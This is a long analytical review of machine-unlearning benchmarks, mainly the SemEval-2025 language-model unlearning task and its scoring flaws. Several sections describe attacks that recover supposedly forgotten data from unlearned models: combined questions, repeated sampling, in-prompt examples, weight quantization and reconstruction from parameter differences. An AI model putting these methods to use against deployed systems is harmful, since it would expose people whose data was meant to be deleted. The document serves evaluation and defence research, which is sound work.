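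The answers can differ because unlearning may change the whole network in a recognisable way. If a method lowers the network's confidence on all faces, the unlearned network is easy to tell from a retrained one, but the lower confidence does not reveal whether the woman was in the training data. For a published method called L1 Sparse, applied to the mixed forget set, RULI was right 54.4% of the time about whether an image had been used, and 81.1% of the time about whether the output for an image came from an unlearned or a retrained network. For SCRUB the two figures were close, at 65.5% and 67.4%.

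Hayes and colleagues describe U-LiRA as a comparison with retrained networks, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment the networks that had never seen an image had unlearned others. Because the contest made a different comparison, a method can do well in their test and badly in the contest without either result being wrong. The contest's entries beat several methods, including L1 Sparse, on F, the contest's measure of forgetting. L1 Sparse's low score was fair under the contest's definition, but the method may have protected the privacy of people in the images to be forgotten better than the score suggests.

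### People who did not ask for deletion

The contest measured forgetting only for people in the forget set. Hayes and colleagues also ran U-LiRA on images in the retain set, before and after unlearning. NegGrad+, which raises the network's error on the forget set while training on the retain set, made nearly 70% of the retain-set images easier to recognise as training data. Other methods, including SCRUB, did the same to a significant share of them. The researchers think that further training on the retain set makes the network memorise it more closely. Most of the leading contest entries also repaired their networks by training on the retain set, so they may have had the same side effect, which neither F nor the utility adjustment would have shown.

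Removing data can expose other people even without such training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues called this the "privacy onion effect" in 2022. They measured how easily LiRA could identify each training example, removed the most exposed ones and trained again. Some examples that had been safe then became easy to identify. A company that deletes some people's data may therefore give others a new reason to request deletion. The contest tested one deletion from one network, and Cadet and colleagues also left repeated deletion to future work.

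Fu, Naderloui and colleagues looked for a similar effect across the whole retain set in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (May 2026). They reported that an existing membership attack correctly identified 80.27% of CIFAR-10 retain-set images as training data before unlearning and 90.87% afterwards. On three other image collections, the share rose by between 6.6 and 11.1 percentage points. The unlearning method in this comparison was full retraining, so a poor approximation did not cause the rise. A competition entry that matched the retrained reference perfectly would have had the same side effect. These shares do not include false alarms. An attack that labelled more images "training data" after unlearning would also show a rise, even if it had become no better at distinguishing training images from others.

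Unlearning can also reduce accuracy on some retained images without noticeably lowering the average. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* found that four unlearning methods kept retain-set accuracy between 94% and 98% on CIFAR-10. On vulnerable images in the retain set, however, their average accuracy was only about 65%, compared with 96% for a retrained network. The contest multiplied F by an average over the retain set, on which such images would have little effect. A model could therefore become less accurate for someone with an unusual face because other people had asked for their data to be deleted.

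### Attackers who kept the old network

All the attacks described so far test one network after unlearning. But an attacker may have used the company's service both before and after the woman's request. Fu and colleagues built an attack for this case, which compares the network's answers before and after unlearning and classifies each image as forgotten, retained or never used. On the TinyImageNet image collection, it classified 95.6% of images correctly against an unlearning method that divides the data among several models and retrains only the affected ones.

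That method removes the data exactly, so the attack detected the change between the old and new networks, not data left in the new one. Even a perfect F could not protect the woman from this attacker, because the contest's definition covers only the network after unlearning. Fu and colleagues tested three defences and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, best balanced privacy and accuracy.

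An attacker who has the parameters of both networks can do more. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, explain that approximate methods usually move the parameters only a little, and that the difference between old and new is roughly

−η × (g_r − α × g_f),

where g_r is the average gradient on a batch of retain-set images, g_f is the gradient on the forgotten image, η is the step size and α is the weight given to forgetting. An attacker can estimate which part comes from the retain set, remove it, and search for an image whose gradient matches what is left. If he succeeds, he has reconstructed an approximation of the woman's photograph from the attempt to delete it. Maheri and colleagues also found that images with larger gradients in the original network were easier for U-LiRA to recognise after unlearning, which may help to predict whose data will be hard to forget.

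WARP, a defence that Maheri and colleagues published in December 2025, changes a network's parameters while trying to preserve its outputs. For example, in many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the output unchanged. WARP searches for changes of this kind that reduce the gradients on the forget set and move the parameters away from their old values, and combines them with an existing unlearning method. In tests with six unlearning methods on three image collections, it reduced the attacker's advantage by up to 64% when the attacker saw only outputs and by up to 92% when the attacker could also read the parameters of both networks.

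A change that leaves every answer the same cannot, by itself, remove anything the network has learned. Some of the 92% may therefore come from hiding the trace of the deletion instead of from better forgetting. That is useful to the woman if she fears this particular attacker, but it means that even resisting an attack that reads parameters does not prove removal. Oleszko's entry should be among the contest's hardest to attack this way, because it replaced 99% of the weights and left little to compare. Methods that kept most of the original weights would give such an attacker more to compare, and the contest's score did not distinguish between these two kinds of method.

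## The SemEval-2025 language model task: score, results and entries

The image classifiers in the NeurIPS competition output ten numbers for each photograph, so the organisers could compare one of those numbers across hundreds of networks. A language model can answer a question in many ways, so the SemEval organisers prompted each unlearned model for particular sentences and facts from the documents and measured how much of the original text it reproduced.

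### Stories, invented people and real people

The task used three types of document. Ramakrishna and colleagues generated 393 short stories with Mixtral, an open language model, using random genres, character names and towns. They avoided published novels because facts about a well-known book also appear in encyclopedia articles and online posts that the model does not have to forget. They also invented 405 people, each with a birth date, social security number, telephone number, email address and home address, and had Mixtral write a short biography of each. The remaining 589 documents were Wikipedia biographies of real people, which OLMo's developers had already used in its original training.

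The forget set had 697 documents and the retain set had 690, whereas the NeurIPS forget set was about 2% of the training images. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) describe the winning entry in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* and note that common unlearning methods become less stable when the forget set is this large.

Entrants developed their code on a public part of the documents. The organisers then ran the code on a private part, with a limit of one hour. Each team could submit five versions and was scored on the best one that finished in time and kept the model useful. Many entrants had never tested their code on a machine with several processors, so the organisers had to modify almost all of it by hand. The team Atyaephyra had a bug that stopped its program early on the seven-billion-parameter (7B) model. After fixing it, the team came third on the one-billion-parameter (1B)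 model, so a low place at 7B doesn't necessarily mean the method was weak.

### From twelve tests to one score

The organisers tested each document with a completion test and a question test. In the completion test, the model receives the document up to a random point in its second half and must continue it. In the question test, it must give a short fact, such as Antoinette Gold's birth date. The questions about invented people follow fixed templates. The organisers generated the others with Mixtral and discarded a question if any of three language models failed to answer it when given the document.

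The organisers scored completions with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the original and the model's text, even if other words come between them. If the original is "was born in Nottingham in 1969" and the model writes "was born in Leeds in 1969", five of the six words match and the score is about 0.83, although the birthplace is wrong. For questions, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly, apart from capital letters.

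Three document types, two kinds of test and two sets give twelve values. For the forget set, the organisers subtracted each value from 1, so that higher is always better. They combined the results into a *task aggregate* with the harmonic mean,

H = 12 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₂),

which low values pull down strongly. The twelve values of the fourth-placed team, Mr. Snuffleupagus, have an ordinary average of 0.56, but their harmonic mean is only 0.387 because the model reproduced just 15% of the real biographies it should have retained. If any value is 0, so is the aggregate.

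The second part of the score comes from a membership inference attack that uses the model's loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. The organisers compared Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with similar biographies that, by their account, the model had never seen. The attack's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the attack cannot tell the two groups apart, so the organisers defined

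membership score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|.

The score is near 0 when the AUC is close to either 1 or 0. An AUC near 1 means under-unlearning, because the model still predicts the forget-set biographies better than texts it was not trained on. An AUC near 0 means over-unlearning, because the model predicts the biographies worse than those texts.

The third part is utility, measured by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The final score is the arithmetic mean of the three parts.

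### The ranking with and without the membership attack

The table gives the official results for the 7B model. The last column averages only the task aggregate and MMLU.

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Final score | Without membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.635 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.708 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.635 |
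| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.436 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.489 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.620 |

The final scores follow from their three parts, apart from a rounding difference of 0.001 for ZJUKLAB. AILS-NTUA won because of its score on the membership attack. Without that part, ZJUKLAB would have led clearly, AILS-NTUA would have tied with YNU for second place, and the last two ranked teams would have swapped places.

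The final score weights its three parts equally, but they affect the ranking differently because they vary over different ranges. The membership score can range from 0 to 1, so it can change the final score by up to a third of a point. The original 7B model had an MMLU accuracy of 0.494, and guessing among four answers gives 0.25, so a team that destroyed all the knowledge that MMLU tests would lose only about 0.08 points. To prevent this, the organisers excluded 7B entries with an MMLU accuracy below 0.371, three quarters of the original.

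The MMLU rule decided first place, because SHA256 had a higher final score than the winner but an MMLU accuracy of 0.275, barely better than guessing. The rule also excluded gradient ascent, a simple baseline that pushes the model away from the forget set without protecting anything else. The baseline had a task aggregate of 0 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.269, but its membership score was 0.912, probably because it damaged the model so badly that familiar and unfamiliar texts looked alike. Its final score of 0.394 would otherwise have placed fourth. P and Garlapati (2025), in *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report a score of 0.409 for their 7B entry, which would also have placed fourth. Their team is missing from the official top five, possibly because of the MMLU rule.

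The organisers set no such minimum for the 1B model because its accuracy was already close to chance before unlearning. The five best 1B entries had MMLU accuracies between 0.242 and 0.250, so the utility part of the score gave almost no information about them. AILS-NTUA won with a score of 0.688 and SHA256 came second with 0.652. In *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Lai and Chen report that their 1B entry forgot effectively but had difficulty keeping the model useful. MMLU is poor at detecting such damage in a model this small.

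The organisers' detailed results probably swap the rows for ZJUKLAB and YNU. The twelve values listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's task aggregate, and those listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives 0.944 for the team's entry.

### Gradient difference and the winning entry

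Gradient ascent raises a model's loss on a text, whereas ordinary training lowers it. If the model gives a word the probability p, the loss on that word is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0. The method has no test for when the model has forgotten enough, so long runs often leave the model producing nonsense.

*Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set. Writing L(F) for the loss on the forget set and L(R) for the loss on the retain set, it minimises

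−L(F) + L(R).

The second term counteracts damage to the retained documents, but the first can still grow without limit.

AILS-NTUA made this more stable by processing the forget set one chunk of 32 examples at a time. Each training step combined one forget-set example with seven from the retain set, and the program made five passes over each chunk. In the team's trials, chunking worked better than processing the whole forget set at once.

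The Atyaephyra team used LoRA, which saves memory and time by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additional matrices, whose output the model adds to that of the original weights. If the matrices remain separate, anyone who removes them gets back the original model with everything it had memorised. The team itself removed them during training whenever it needed the original model's probabilities. A developer who wants to delete data with LoRA must merge the matrices into the weights and destroy the old copy, and the contest's tests did not check for either step.

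Two other leading teams changed the forgetting step. Chen, Luo and Tang (2025), in *YNU at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained the model on randomly chosen tokens in place of the forget-set text, then alternated between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, proposed a more controllable forgetting loss. According to the organisers, the team minimised 1 / L(F) instead of −L(F), where L(F) is the loss on the forget set. As L(F) grows, 1 / L(F) approaches 0 and training does less to raise L(F) further.

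### Negative preference optimisation and merged models

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) adapts a technique that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps only the rejected answers, which here are the forget-set texts. If r is the probability that the current model gives to such a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it, the loss is

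(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

averaged over the forget set. β is a positive constant that controls how quickly the pressure to forget fades. At the start, r is 1. As the model forgets, r approaches 0 and so does the loss, which cannot fall any further. With β = 1, a text that has become a hundred times less probable than at the start contributes only about 2% as strongly to the next step as it did at first. This makes a collapse less likely than under gradient ascent, but does not rule it out.

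ZJUKLAB combined NPO with two terms for the retain set, one for ordinary training and one that keeps the model's word probabilities close to a target. The team trained two models with different settings, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and then merged the changes training had made to their weights. The merging method, TIES, discards the smallest changes, chooses a common direction for each weight and averages the changes that agree with it.

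Merging the two models worked very well on the public documents. The model that forgot too much had an AUC of 0.022 and the other had 0.818, while the merged model had 0.501. The merged model's final score was 0.806, but the same method scored 0.487 on the private documents. Xu and colleagues suspect that differences between the two sets of documents caused the drop. The balance also depended on the merging method, since the four alternatives they tried scored between 0.244 and 0.561.

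Results with NPO varied between teams. In *NLPART at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Sabzevari, Molazadeh Oskuee and colleagues (2025) combined it with ordinary fine-tuning and found that the model preserved its knowledge of the retain set well but did not forget enough.

### Changing the model's internal representations

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) does not work on the model's answers directly. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activation. RMU pushes the activations of forget-set texts towards a fixed random direction, and keeps those of retain-set texts where they were. Let M(t) be the activation of token t in the model under training, M₀(t) its activation in the original model, u a random vector of length 1 and c a constant. RMU minimises

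average over F of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over R of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²,

where α sets the importance of the retain set.

Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used an adaptive version that replaces c with β‖M₀(t)‖, so the push is proportional to the size of the original activation. They trained three consecutive layers at a time and tried every such group in the 16-layer 1B model. The best final score, 0.554, came from layers 12 to 14, counting from 0. They conclude that factual knowledge is easier to remove from later layers.

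The membership score mainly accounts for this result. Applying RMU to layers 12 to 14 gave a membership score of 0.835 but a task aggregate of only 0.565, while layers 5 to 7 gave the highest aggregate, 0.637. In either case, RMU leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. If those layers help recall Antoinette Gold's birth date, RMU keeps their contribution and scrambles what comes after it. A retrained model would have no reason to map her biography to a random direction, so RMU is not designed to match that reference.

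SHA256 chose the layers at the other end. To find where the model recalls facts, Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, gave it 125 questions about invented people and added noise to its representation of each name, so that it answered wrongly. They then restored the original activations at one position and layer after another. Restoring them in layers 0 to 5 brought back the right answer, so they applied gradient difference only there. They also increased the weight of the retain set whenever the model began to lose it. If the loss on the retain set has risen by Δ since the first pass, the weight is

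α = 0.3 × 6^Δ + 0.8,

within fixed limits. It is 1.1 at the start and 2.6 once the loss has risen by 1.

The two teams edited opposite ends of the same 1B model, and both finished in the top four. A good score therefore does not show that a team found where the model stored the facts. Damaging an early or a late layer can stop the model from giving the answer equally well, whatever the other layers contain.

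Agrawal and Huang suggest that SHA256 lost so much utility at 7B because the private data were about twice as large as the public data, so their program trained for too long. The organisers' figures don't support this. The organisers count 4,394 test examples in all, and Agrawal and Huang count 2,780 in the public part, which leaves about 1,600 for the private part. Even if the organisers ran the program on both parts together, it would have had only about 1.6 times as much data as in development.

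### Opposite failures with the same score

ZJUKLAB's membership score of 0.048 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. An AUC of 0.976 would mean the model still fit the forget-set biographies much better than biographies it wasn't trained on, while 0.024 would mean it fit them much worse.

Ramakrishna and colleagues write that the low score suggests incomplete removal from the parameters. Xu and colleagues do not report the AUC of their official entry, but their own experiments make over-unlearning the more likely explanation, although this evidence is indirect. Their model that forgot too much had a membership score of 0.045 and a task aggregate of 0.968 on the public documents, close to the official entry's 0.048 and 0.944. Their model that forgot too little had a task aggregate of only 0.659.

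Mr. Snuffleupagus seems to have failed in the other direction. Dosajh and Sanghi give 0.872 as their 7B membership score, but that would make their final score 0.581, not the 0.376 they report. If 0.872 is instead the AUC, the membership score is 0.256, which matches the official value. Their model evidently still retained traces of the biographies it was meant to forget.

Unlearning too little and unlearning too much both expose the people concerned, because an attacker can reverse his rule against a model that over-unlearns. With an AUC of 0.024, the reversed rule would correctly rank a forgotten biography and an unseen one 97.6% of the time. But a developer cannot tell from a score near 0 alone whether to unlearn more or less.

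In the winning team's experiments, the model moved quickly from one failure to the other. The AUC was 0.94 after four passes over each chunk and 0.29 after seven. Five passes gave an average membership score of 0.883, with a standard deviation of 0.104 over three runs. The winner thus did well partly because it stopped when the AUC was near 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 is compatible with removal, but any method that gradually makes familiar texts less predictable to the model will pass through that value, whether or not it removes what the model learned from them.

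### A reference that the organisers left out

The organisers did not use a retrained reference model because of the cost of repeating OLMo's original training. This reason holds for the Wikipedia biographies, which were in the original training data. But 798 of the 1,387 documents were invented for the contest and were used only in the organisers' short further training. For these, a suitable reference is the public OLMo model after the same further training on the retain set alone. TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini and colleagues about fictitious authors, uses this kind of reference.

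The organisers raised a similar idea. They said they kept the private documents secret partly because entrants might otherwise retrain OLMo from scratch on the retain set and score highly. Retraining from scratch would have been expensive, but further training on the retain set would have been easy.

Premptis and colleagues trained the public 7B model for ten passes on the retain set, using LoRA. On the public documents, this reference model had a task aggregate of 0.844 and a membership score of 0.898. They do not give its MMLU accuracy, but if it kept the original 0.494, its final score would be about 0.745.

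ZJUKLAB's merged model scored 0.806 on the public documents, higher than the reference model, which never saw the forget set and which unlearning is supposed to approximate. ZJUKLAB's task aggregate there was 0.939, compared with 0.844 for the reference. Because the reference reproduces the retain set almost perfectly, a model can get an aggregate well above 0.844 only by reproducing less of the forget set than the reference does. The score therefore rewards over-unlearning, at least until the membership attack detects it.

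One reference model is enough to show this. A test that compares whole distributions, like the one at NeurIPS, would need many more, and training hundreds of 7B models would be expensive even with LoRA. But a few reference models would have been enough to replace the organisers' targets of 0 for the forget set and 0.5 for the AUC with realistic ones.

### Forgetting too much

The table compares the reference with the winning entry. Each number is the share of the original text or of the correct answers that the model reproduced. The reference values come from the public documents and the winner's from the private ones, so small differences mean little.

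| Test | Forget set, reference | Forget set, winner | Retain set, reference | Retain set, winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, completions | 0.162 | 0.037 | 1.000 | 0.493 |
| Stories, questions | 0.012 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 0.758 |
| Invented people, completions | 0.594 | 0.014 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Invented people, questions | 0.194 | 0.002 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| Real people, completions | 0.205 | 0.021 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
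| Real people, questions | 0.026 | 0.049 | 1.000 | 0.844 |

The gap is largest in completing the biographies of invented people. The reference reproduces 59% of the text because the biographies share stock phrases, such as "her home address is". It also answers about one question in five correctly, because every email address is the person's name followed by the same provider. The winner's model does neither. It has lost general patterns that it could have learned from the retained biographies alone.

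Premptis and colleagues asked two models for Antoinette Gold's birth date. The reference model gave a plausible but wrong date, 2 May 1980, while their unlearned model produced an endless "252525". The contest counts both answers as perfect forgetting, although the second shows that something was deleted.

Unlearning also damaged the model's output on documents it should have kept. The winner reproduced only 49% of the retained stories and 56% of the retained Wikipedia texts. When asked to continue the biography of a voice actress from the retain set, the model gave a few correct words and then repeated the number 10. Premptis and colleagues report the same fault on ordinary requests unrelated to the contest. They found that training on one example at a time nearly always kept the text coherent but took too long for the contest.

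ZJUKLAB's model had a similar fault. When Xu and colleagues asked it 50 general-knowledge questions, it answered 35% correctly, down from 88% before unlearning. Asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it repeated the digit 6. Yet its MMLU accuracy on the public documents was 0.480, almost as high as before unlearning. A multiple-choice test can miss this kind of damage because the model only has to pick one of four answers, not write a sentence. The contest's minimum MMLU score therefore excluded models that had lost knowledge but not models that could no longer write normal answers.

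The organisers found that the 7B results for MMLU formed two clusters, one on each side of the 0.371 minimum, with most entries above it. They suspect that teams tuned their programs to stop before accuracy fell below the minimum. The organisers' selection rule may also have contributed, since it picked each team's best version from those that had kept enough utility. Either way, an MMLU accuracy just above the minimum reflects the rules more than how well a method preserves the model's other abilities.

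### What a fixed set of prompts can miss

The forget-set prompts had fixed wording, and the exact-match rule could reward a model that had forgotten nothing. A model that answered "August 9, 1988" instead of the expected "1988-08-09" would have revealed Antoinette Gold's birth date and earned full marks for forgetting it. In a question about a retained document, the winner's model was asked who had founded a band. It gave the two correct names, then kept writing about the band's albums. The rule counts that as a wrong answer in the retain set and would count it as successful forgetting in the forget set.

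ROUGE-L has a related weakness because it weights every word equally. If the expected continuation has 40 words and the model reproduces only a social security number, the score is about 0.03, which becomes 0.97 after the organisers subtract it from 1. Xu and colleagues make the same objection, using the example of an email address within a long answer.

Even the original model's recall depended on the wording of the prompt. Premptis and colleagues prompted it with the opening of an invented biography, adding small errors. It still gave the right telephone number when they inserted or deleted a word, but gave a wrong one when they misspelled the person's name and changed her birth date. The number was still stored in the model, so failing to produce it in response to one prompt is weak evidence that it is gone. The contest did not test models with rephrased prompts, brief retraining or compressed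 weights, all of which later researchers used to attack unlearned models.

### How far to trust the membership attack

The membership attack can detect incomplete unlearning that the prompts miss, as intended. It showed that Mr. Snuffleupagus's model was under-unlearned, and it gave AUC values near 1 for the winner's method when training stopped too early. But the organisers used only one attack and ran it only on the Wikipedia biographies, not on the documents about invented people, which contain the social security numbers and most resemble the data that someone would want a company to delete.

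This attack applies the same measure to every example, as did the weaker attacks that Hayes and colleagues tested on images, so it may make unlearning look safer than it is. Using a set of shadow models for each example would fix this, but that takes much more computation for language models than for image models.

The two groups of texts must also be alike in everything except membership. If the texts a model trained on differ from the others in date or subject, an attack may succeed by recognising that difference, and its AUC is then weak evidence about training. The organisers took their attack from a framework by Duan and colleagues. Xu and colleagues cite that group's 2024 paper, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, and work by Meeus and colleagues from the same year as reasons for doubt.

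The contest's data show signs of such a difference. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.46 on OLMo before the organisers trained it further. The organisers say OLMo had already seen the forget-set biographies in its original training. That should have pushed the AUC above 0.5, so if they are right, the attack failed to detect the original training. Xu and colleagues believe the biographies are newer than OLMo's training data, which would mean the forget-set texts were slightly harder to predict from the start. The reference model that Premptis and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.449, so the correct target was probably about 0.45. A model that behaved exactly like this reference would have lost 0.10 of its membership score, or about 0.03 of its final score.

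This bias is too small to explain the winner's 0.219 lead over ZJUKLAB but larger than the 0.017 gap between second and third place. The organisers report one result for each entry, without a margin of error. Premptis and colleagues found a spread of 0.104 between runs of one method, which is also enough to move a final score by about 0.035.

Finally, an AUC of 0.5, the ideal value, can hide two opposite failures. Suppose a method leaves half of the forget-set biographies with a lower loss than any unseen text, and the other half with a higher loss than any unseen text. A forgotten biography then has a lower loss than an unseen one exactly half the time, so the AUC is 0.5 and the membership score is 1. Yet an attacker with two cutoffs could identify every forgotten biography without error. The NeurIPS organisers had added a double-threshold attack to detect patterns like this, but the SemEval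 score would have missed it. A method that forgets some documents too much and others too little could produce a milder version of the same pattern.

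## Later attacks on unlearned language models and what the SemEval tests would have missed

Three studies that tested unlearned language models more rigorously appeared in October 2024, a month after the SemEval organisers released their data and three months before they evaluated the entries. Other researchers have since added more attacks. The studies discussed here did not attack any SemEval entry, only other models altered with the same families of methods. Any conclusion about an entry is therefore an inference from its family, and the entry's own settings may have made it more or less resistant to attack.

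Ramakrishna and colleagues summarise every team's method, including those of the lower-placed teams. The table matches the main families with the attacks described below.

| Method family | SemEval teams that used it | Attacks on this family |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | AILS-NTUA, YNU, SHA256, JU-CSE-NLP'25, Cyber for AI | Repeated sampling, examples in the prompt, training on other forgotten facts |
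| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | ZJUKLAB, Atyaephyra, NLPART | Repeated sampling, examples in the prompt, rounded weights, further training |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Mr. Snuffleupagus | Altered multiple-choice questions, examples in the prompt, training on other forgotten facts |
| Training on refusals | NLPART | Combined questions |

### Questions about two people at once

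Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 papers from 2024. They found that 82% tested unlearning with two separate lists of questions, one about what the model should forget and one about what it should keep. SemEval did the same. They then tried questions that combined material from both categories. They assumed the weakest attacker they considered reasonable, an ordinary user who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic and cannot see the model's weights.

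Their first test used TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They combined a question about an author in the forget set with one about an author in the retain set. In their example, the model has to name one author born in Astana and another born in Accra. A model retrained without the forget set named the second author correctly, but for the first it wrote only that he was known for historical fiction.

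The unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. A model trained with preference optimisation to refuse questions about the forget set refused to answer either. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise forget-set questions and then distorts the model's input. The classifier wrongly classified the pair as an ordinary question, and the model named both authors. Both methods did well when the researchers asked the retain-set questions alone. Gradient ascent scored about the same with and without the second question, although its scores were lower overall.

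The combined prompt contains no more information about the forgotten author than the original question, so it cannot have taught the model his name. Every SemEval prompt concerned a single document, and neither failure would have lowered an entry's score. NLPART's model is the most likely to have the first failure, because the team combined NPO with training on evasive answers. The leading teams did not train their models to refuse. Their methods are closer to gradient ascent, the most stable method in this test, so the result is weak evidence against those methods.

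A second test used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Thaker and colleagues took ordinary MMLU questions, which the model should still answer, and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text the model had unlearned. After unlearning with RMU, the accuracy of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, fell by 28%, to little better than guessing. The drop came from unlearning rather than harder questions, since the original model generally became more accurate with the same change, probably because the new answer was easy to rule out.

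This attack reveals damage to knowledge the model should have kept, but does not recover forgotten knowledge. Mr. Snuffleupagus, the team that used a version of RMU, had the highest MMLU accuracy of the top five 7B entries. SemEval used unaltered MMLU questions, so the contest could not have shown whether the team's model had this fault. A comparable test would put the name of a forgotten person among the wrong answers.

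Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that returns a refusal if a question or answer contains the full name of a forgotten author. On the largest TOFU forget set, the filter refused 99.7% of the questions and missed only one, which gave just the author's surname. It left every answer about the retain set correct. The same kind of filter would have done equally well on SemEval's questions about invented people, because they name the person. But SemEval was harder to game than TOFU, because entrants had to produce an altered model and the membership attack used the model's loss, which could have exposed an unchanged model behind the filter.

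Changing the question format can also bring back information. Thaker and colleagues cite earlier work by Lynch and colleagues, who found that a model trained to forget Harry Potter through sentence completion still answered multiple-choice questions about him. SemEval used both completions and direct questions, which gave some protection against this, but the wording of each was fixed.

### Asking the same question many times

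At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable one, so the same question gets the same answer. Most deployed systems instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the model gives the correct year of Antoinette Gold's birth only the second-highest probability, greedy decoding never reveals it, but repeated random sampling eventually will.

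Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, worked out how much a given number of answers can prove. Suppose an examiner samples n answers to one question and none of them leaks the secret. He can then say with 95% confidence that the probability of a leak in the next answer is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every sampled answer is clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak is about 0.3% after 1,000 answers and about 3% after 100. After a single answer it is 95%, which is almost no assurance. Scholten and colleagues report that, for every leading unlearning method they tested, sampling retrieved most or all of the supposedly forgotten information.

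The risk of a leak grows with the number of attempts. If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, 64 answers have a 47% chance of leaking it at least once. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) defines leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. The researchers tested models on TOFU, WMDP and the news articles of another benchmark, MUSE, and found that leakage rose sharply with k. They explain that the first token of a secret may be improbable after unlearning, but if the model happens to produce it, it often produces the rest with high confidence.

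One of their examples asks for the new number of a bus route to Hel in Poland, formerly route 666. Under greedy decoding, models that had unlearned the article with gradient difference, NPO or a variant of NPO produced irrelevant text. When the researchers drew 64 answers from each model, all three gave the right number, 669, at least once, but so did a model retrained without the article. Because 669 is close to 666, a model may produce it by chance in 64 attempts, so the leak alone does not prove that anything remained. The evidence of incomplete unlearning is how much more an unlearned model leaks than the retrained one.

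Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that almost all the methods ranked in the same order whether one answer was sampled or many. Like the stronger attacks on image classifiers, repeated sampling affects a method's apparent protection more than its ranking. This finding therefore does not suggest that another team should have won SemEval, although gradient difference and NPO were the two most common families among the leading entries.

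They count LUME, the benchmark behind the SemEval task, among the tests that rely almost entirely on deterministic answers. So the contest's completion and question scores would have missed a secret that appeared only under sampling. The membership attack might have caught some of it, because the loss depends on the probability of the correct text even when that text is not the model's first choice. But the organisers applied the attack only to Wikipedia biographies, so it could not reveal anything about Antoinette Gold.

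The winner's model may have been less vulnerable to sampling simply because it gave nearly all its probability to the "252525" it produced in place of her birth date. Further samples would then reveal little. Scholten and colleagues deliberately use a similar effect in their defence, which trains the model to be more certain of its non-revealing answers on the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model should keep its variety of answers and only stop producing the secret. Their objection is reasonable under the retrained standard, because a model that never saw a birth date would probably vary its guesses.

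Their own remedy, RULE, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, it reduced leakage almost to zero, even with 128 samples per question. This is valuable if the aim is to withhold the information, but it is weaker evidence that the model resembles one retrained without the forget set, because a retrained model can sometimes guess correctly.

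### Examples in the prompt

An attacker without access to the weights can also put other questions and answers on the forgotten topic before the question he wants answered. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B five such examples, taken from a separate part of the data, before biology questions from WMDP.

The original model had an accuracy of 0.517 with these examples. After NPO the accuracy was 0.511, after gradient difference 0.394 and after RMU 0.294. For RepSelect, a method that Sondej and colleagues designed to resist such attacks, it was 0.001. The original model's accuracy is a useful ceiling, but the differences between these scores do not show how much knowledge the examples brought back. The researchers had stopped every method before it changed the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by more than a small fixed amount, and under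 this limit some methods removed little in the first place.

SemEval used no prompts of this kind. Its private questions about invented people would have suited the attack, since an attacker could show the model several forgotten birth dates in the expected format and then ask for another person's. The dates are random, so the examples would not help the attacker guess that date.

### Rounding the weights

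Developers often *quantize* a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 values within a block of weights. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.10 and 0.13, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.104 to 0.109. The old and new weights both round to 0.10, so quantization undoes the change. If this happens to enough weights, the forgotten knowledge may return. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues describe this attack in *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization*.

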